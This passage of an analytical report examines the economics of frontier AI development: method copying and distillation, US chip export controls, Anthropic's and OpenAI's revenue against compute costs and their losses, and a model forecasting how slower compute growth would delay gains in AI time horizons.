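Copying methods helps more, but it takes time. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept making progress. The leaders can also copy the developers behind them. DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that avoids training a second model to judge the first, and many other developers adopted it. MiniMax and Z.ai use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs, which they would not do if copying removed most of the need for research.

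Epoch AI considers distillation the most useful of these methods for a poorer developer, and guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. A much smaller model cannot learn to do everything a large one can, and distilled models often do better on benchmarks than in general use. The developer still has to build its own tasks and run its own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings. The leaders can also keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers.

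However, savings from different methods multiply. Suppose a developer would normally spend nine dollars on experiments for every dollar on the final run, as OpenAI did in 2024. If it could copy enough to skip two thirds of the experiments, its total would fall from $10 to $4. If distillation then cut the cost of the remaining work fourfold, the total would be $1, closing the tenfold gap. Neither saving is absurd by itself. Epoch AI mostly considers the methods one at a time, and it accepts that another breakthrough like reasoning models could let poorer developers catch up.

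The evidence from MiniMax and Z.ai makes the first saving doubtful, since they still need many experiments. Distillation is also limited because a developer that learns from the leaders' released models learns what those companies could do some months earlier. It can come very close to the leaders, but it needs discoveries of its own to overtake them. A lag of several months may be acceptable to a developer that wants to sell cheap models for common tasks. It is a serious disadvantage if the leading companies' best models speed up those companies' research, an effect Epoch AI expects to matter much more in the next few years.

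### Export controls on Chinese developers

Chinese developers are often short of chips rather than money. In October 2022 the US government stopped exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the rules by slowing the connections between chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The government banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023. It has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and of the machines that China would need to make the most advanced chips itself.

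DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. DeepSeek grew out of his hedge fund and did not depend on venture investors. Larger Chinese companies have even more to spend. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But the embargo keeps it from freely buying Nvidia's best chips, which an American company with as much money could buy if it were willing to wait its turn.

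MiniMax and Z.ai face both a shortage of chips and tighter budgets than Anthropic's. If more chips were on the market, they might get more computing for each dollar, but they would still have less to spend.

The controls have not completely cut off Chinese developers, who can smuggle chips or rent them from cloud companies, including in other countries. When they rent, their access again depends on price. The US government has also changed the rules several times. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, which is older and slower than its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

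Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had probably not changed much but could soon grow. American companies were building data centers with millions of GPUs, while Chinese companies faced export controls and slow progress in making their own AI chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap in capabilities may already be widening. Epoch AI thinks this gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is much less certain about later years, because China could eventually produce enough advanced chips of its own.

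## Whether revenue can pay for further growth

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was well above the cost of its computing, while OpenAI was still spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Both companies plan to use far more computing, and their revenue has to grow quickly to pay for it.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
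|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.63 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.82 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.80 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | About $12.5 billion | About $0.80 |

OpenAI has not published its compute spending for the third quarter, so the table uses one-fourth of its $50 billion budget for the year. Anthropic's compute figure for the first half comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

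Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger (2026) report in *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* that Anthropic had an operating loss of about $8 billion in 2025. They credit the company's later turnaround to Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026 that made Anthropic the leader in AI agents for programming.

The improvement stopped in the third quarter. From the first quarter to the second, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its compute spending by about $2.3 billion, so each extra dollar spent on compute came with about $3 of extra revenue. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, which is about $1.25 of extra revenue for each extra dollar spent on compute.

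The two companies' ratios are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was $693 million, according to Rijo. Nearly all of the difference came from revaluing its convertible notes.

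Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion and can exchange the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, those shares are worth $9 billion. The company must record a debt of about $9 billion and an expense of $8 billion, even though it has paid nothing. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the real cost, because they own a smaller part of the company.

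Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash over the same six months. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment, which left about $3.45 billion. Tully calculates an operating profit of $1.62 billion, excluding non-cash costs such as employees' shares. The timing of payments and interest on Anthropic's savings probably explain much of the remaining gap between that profit and the cash flow.

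In the third quarter, revaluation again accounted for most of the net loss, $21.9 billion of $23.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic made about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

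### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributes roughly $40 billion of that loss to the same kind of revaluation. Even without those charges, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion, 1.6 times its revenue.

| OpenAI in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
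| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

These losses exclude share-based pay, which added another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

OpenAI's costs, calculated as revenue plus the adjusted loss, rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. They grew by more dollars than revenue did but by a smaller percentage. If both kept growing at their third-quarter rates, revenue would overtake costs in about a year, but it would have to reach about $50 billion a quarter by then.

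OpenAI told investors that its run-rate revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, after press reports that month had put it near $70 billion. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) that the discrepancy fed talk of an AI bubble. The lower figure fits the quarterly results much better, because a run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion of revenue in September alone, more than half of the quarter's total.

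### How much revenue Anthropic's contracts require

Under its payment schedule, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and an average of $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. At the third quarter's ratio, it would need $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it owes.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic honours every contract, signs no new ones, and spreads the payments evenly within each period. The first row of the table uses the ratio at which Anthropic would break even before share-based pay and donations if its other costs stayed at 27% of revenue, as in the third quarter.

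| Revenue per dollar of compute | Revenue needed, October 2026 to September 2027 | Growth per quarter this requires | Average yearly revenue needed from then to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.37 (break-even) | $97 billion | 15% | $161 billion |
| $1.72 (third quarter) | $122 billion | 25% | $202 billion |
| $2.08 (second quarter) | $147 billion | 34% | $244 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the company would have to roughly triple its revenue to keep its present ratio through 2030. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone, so the growth needed in the first year is well below its recent pace. But the company would have to sustain that growth as its revenue became much larger.

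Anthropic's savings could cover a long period without growth. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and other costs didn't rise, the company would fall about $21 billion short in the first year and $68 billion short each year after that, or roughly $240 billion in total by the end of 2030. It had about $250 billion after its listing and the accompanying private sale. That would leave almost no margin if revenue fell, and a company that had stopped growing would find it hard to raise more money.

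The contract total leaves out payments under agreements without a fixed price, which would raise the revenue Anthropic needs. Ending any contracts early would lower it. Payments fall to an average of about $30 billion a year after 2030, mainly because chip leases will have expired, but Anthropic would need new chips by then.

OpenAI's revenue is further from covering its planned growth. The company forecasts about $750 billion of compute spending through 2030. If that total includes 2026, spending would average $175 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, three and a half times its run-rate revenue in September. Revenue of $175 billion a year would leave nothing for staff and other costs.

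### Whether the growth can last

Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown in Anthropic's growth to unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Rijo reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

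Customers that spend heavily can sharply reduce their spending. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already reduced their use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because of the cost. Anthropic relies on a few large customers, and Kahn argues that if they left, its fixed computing payments would strain its finances. The company expects its growth rate to decline.

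PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* also treats Anthropic's dependence on businesses that use Claude for programming as a risk. Its analysts estimate that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months. They add that customers who have built Claude into their systems would find it expensive to switch, so Anthropic could keep many of them after losing its lead. Those customers can still use a competitor's lower price to negotiate, so the expense of switching protects Anthropic's sales better than its prices.

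Prices are already falling. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or a tenth. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively, and its revenue still rose by almost 50%. Lower prices can increase revenue if usage rises enough, but the extra use requires more computing.

Anthropic plans to restore its margin by replacing expensive short-term computing with long-term capacity. TechCrunch thought the lower margin was more likely temporary than lasting (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). To restore the second quarter's ratio, Anthropic would have had to save about $1.75 billion of the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term computing. Short-term prices would therefore explain the whole decline only if long-term contracts were about a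 third cheaper.

Ed Zitron argued before the prospectus came out that an earlier projection of operating profit depended on favourable accounting for compute, according to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*. The $3.93 billion of operating cash flow is harder to explain by favourable accounting, although a company can temporarily improve its cash flow by paying suppliers later.

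Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue. If that is right, the existing models are very profitable and most compute spending goes to developing new ones. But Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, and the two figures add up to more than the $8.9 billion Anthropic reported for all compute and infrastructure. The $9.7 billion may include other research costs.

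### Dependence on investors and the risk of a bubble

OpenAI depends on new investment much more than Anthropic does. Dotan and colleagues report that OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion to last until a stock-market listing in 2027. That amount would cover just over eight months of losses at the third-quarter rate, though OpenAI's cash spending may differ from its reported losses and it may still have money from earlier rounds.

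In a bubble, investors pay more for companies or equipment than later earnings can justify. The Straits Times reported that investors were growing nervous about the sums going into AI (2026, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*). Anthropic's shares nevertheless closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were willing to fund a leading developer in a weak market, but one day's gain does not show that later earnings will justify the price.

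Epoch AI expected companies' spending on AI chips and data centers to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, or about $108 billion a year, which is roughly a ninth of that spending. They used only 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so most of the equipment has to pay for itself from other sources, such as advertising and other cloud customers. Some of the investments in that equipment could fail even if both developers paid all their bills.

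### What slower funding would do to training

A fall in investment would probably not reduce Anthropic's computing much at first, because the company has already contracted for capacity and has savings to pay for it. If Anthropic had to cut back, it could start with short-term rentals. OpenAI would have to slow its spending sooner.

If a developer's yearly spending stopped growing and it kept dividing the money the same way, its largest training run could still grow as computing became cheaper. If computation per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, as it has recently, a tenfold increase in the run's computation would take almost six years, compared with less than a year and a half at the fivefold yearly growth of recent frontier runs.

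*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities, as measured by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

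In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the training methods *A*, and methods improve as developers spend compute *E* on experiments:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The exponent *β* allows for new ideas becoming harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra experiments help. When experimental compute grows steadily, methods improve at *λ*/*β* times its growth rate. More compute therefore helps twice, through larger training runs and through better methods. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, the result is:

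growth rate of *Y* = constant × growth rate of R&D compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon, so the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month, about 20 times as long, would take five years instead of two and a half.

The model assumes that each 1% increase in training compute raises the time horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this assumption on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. This rose to 95% when they adjusted for how well each model balanced its size against the amount of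 its training text. The gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the test decisive.

"Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns" estimates how much AI progress would be delayed under OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete tasks that take a person a month, succeeding half the time, would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute growth didn't slow. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. OpenAI has changed its spending forecast several times since, so these dates are only illustrative.

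The forecast also assumes that progress in training methods is limited by experimental compute rather than the supply of researchers. If AI systems could do much of the research and find better methods without more compute, progress might speed up even as funding slowed. Anthropic is counting on something like this. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves its successors as the company's core business plan, and Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". But it has also contracted for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, so it evidently still expects to need much more compute.

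### When spending meets the limits of the economy

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the AI industry only until they use most of its computing power. Epoch AI calculates that the two would use roughly 80% of the world's AI compute within five years if 2025's growth rates continued.

After that, they could grow only as fast as the world adds computing. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so $8 trillion would be around 7% of today's output. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

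Epoch does not expect progress to stop when this happens. Even if yearly spending levelled off, companies would keep adding chips for years, and new chips would keep improving. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. Their model implies that the time horizon would double every 21 to 32 months if spending stayed flat and each dollar bought 30 to 49% more computing every year.
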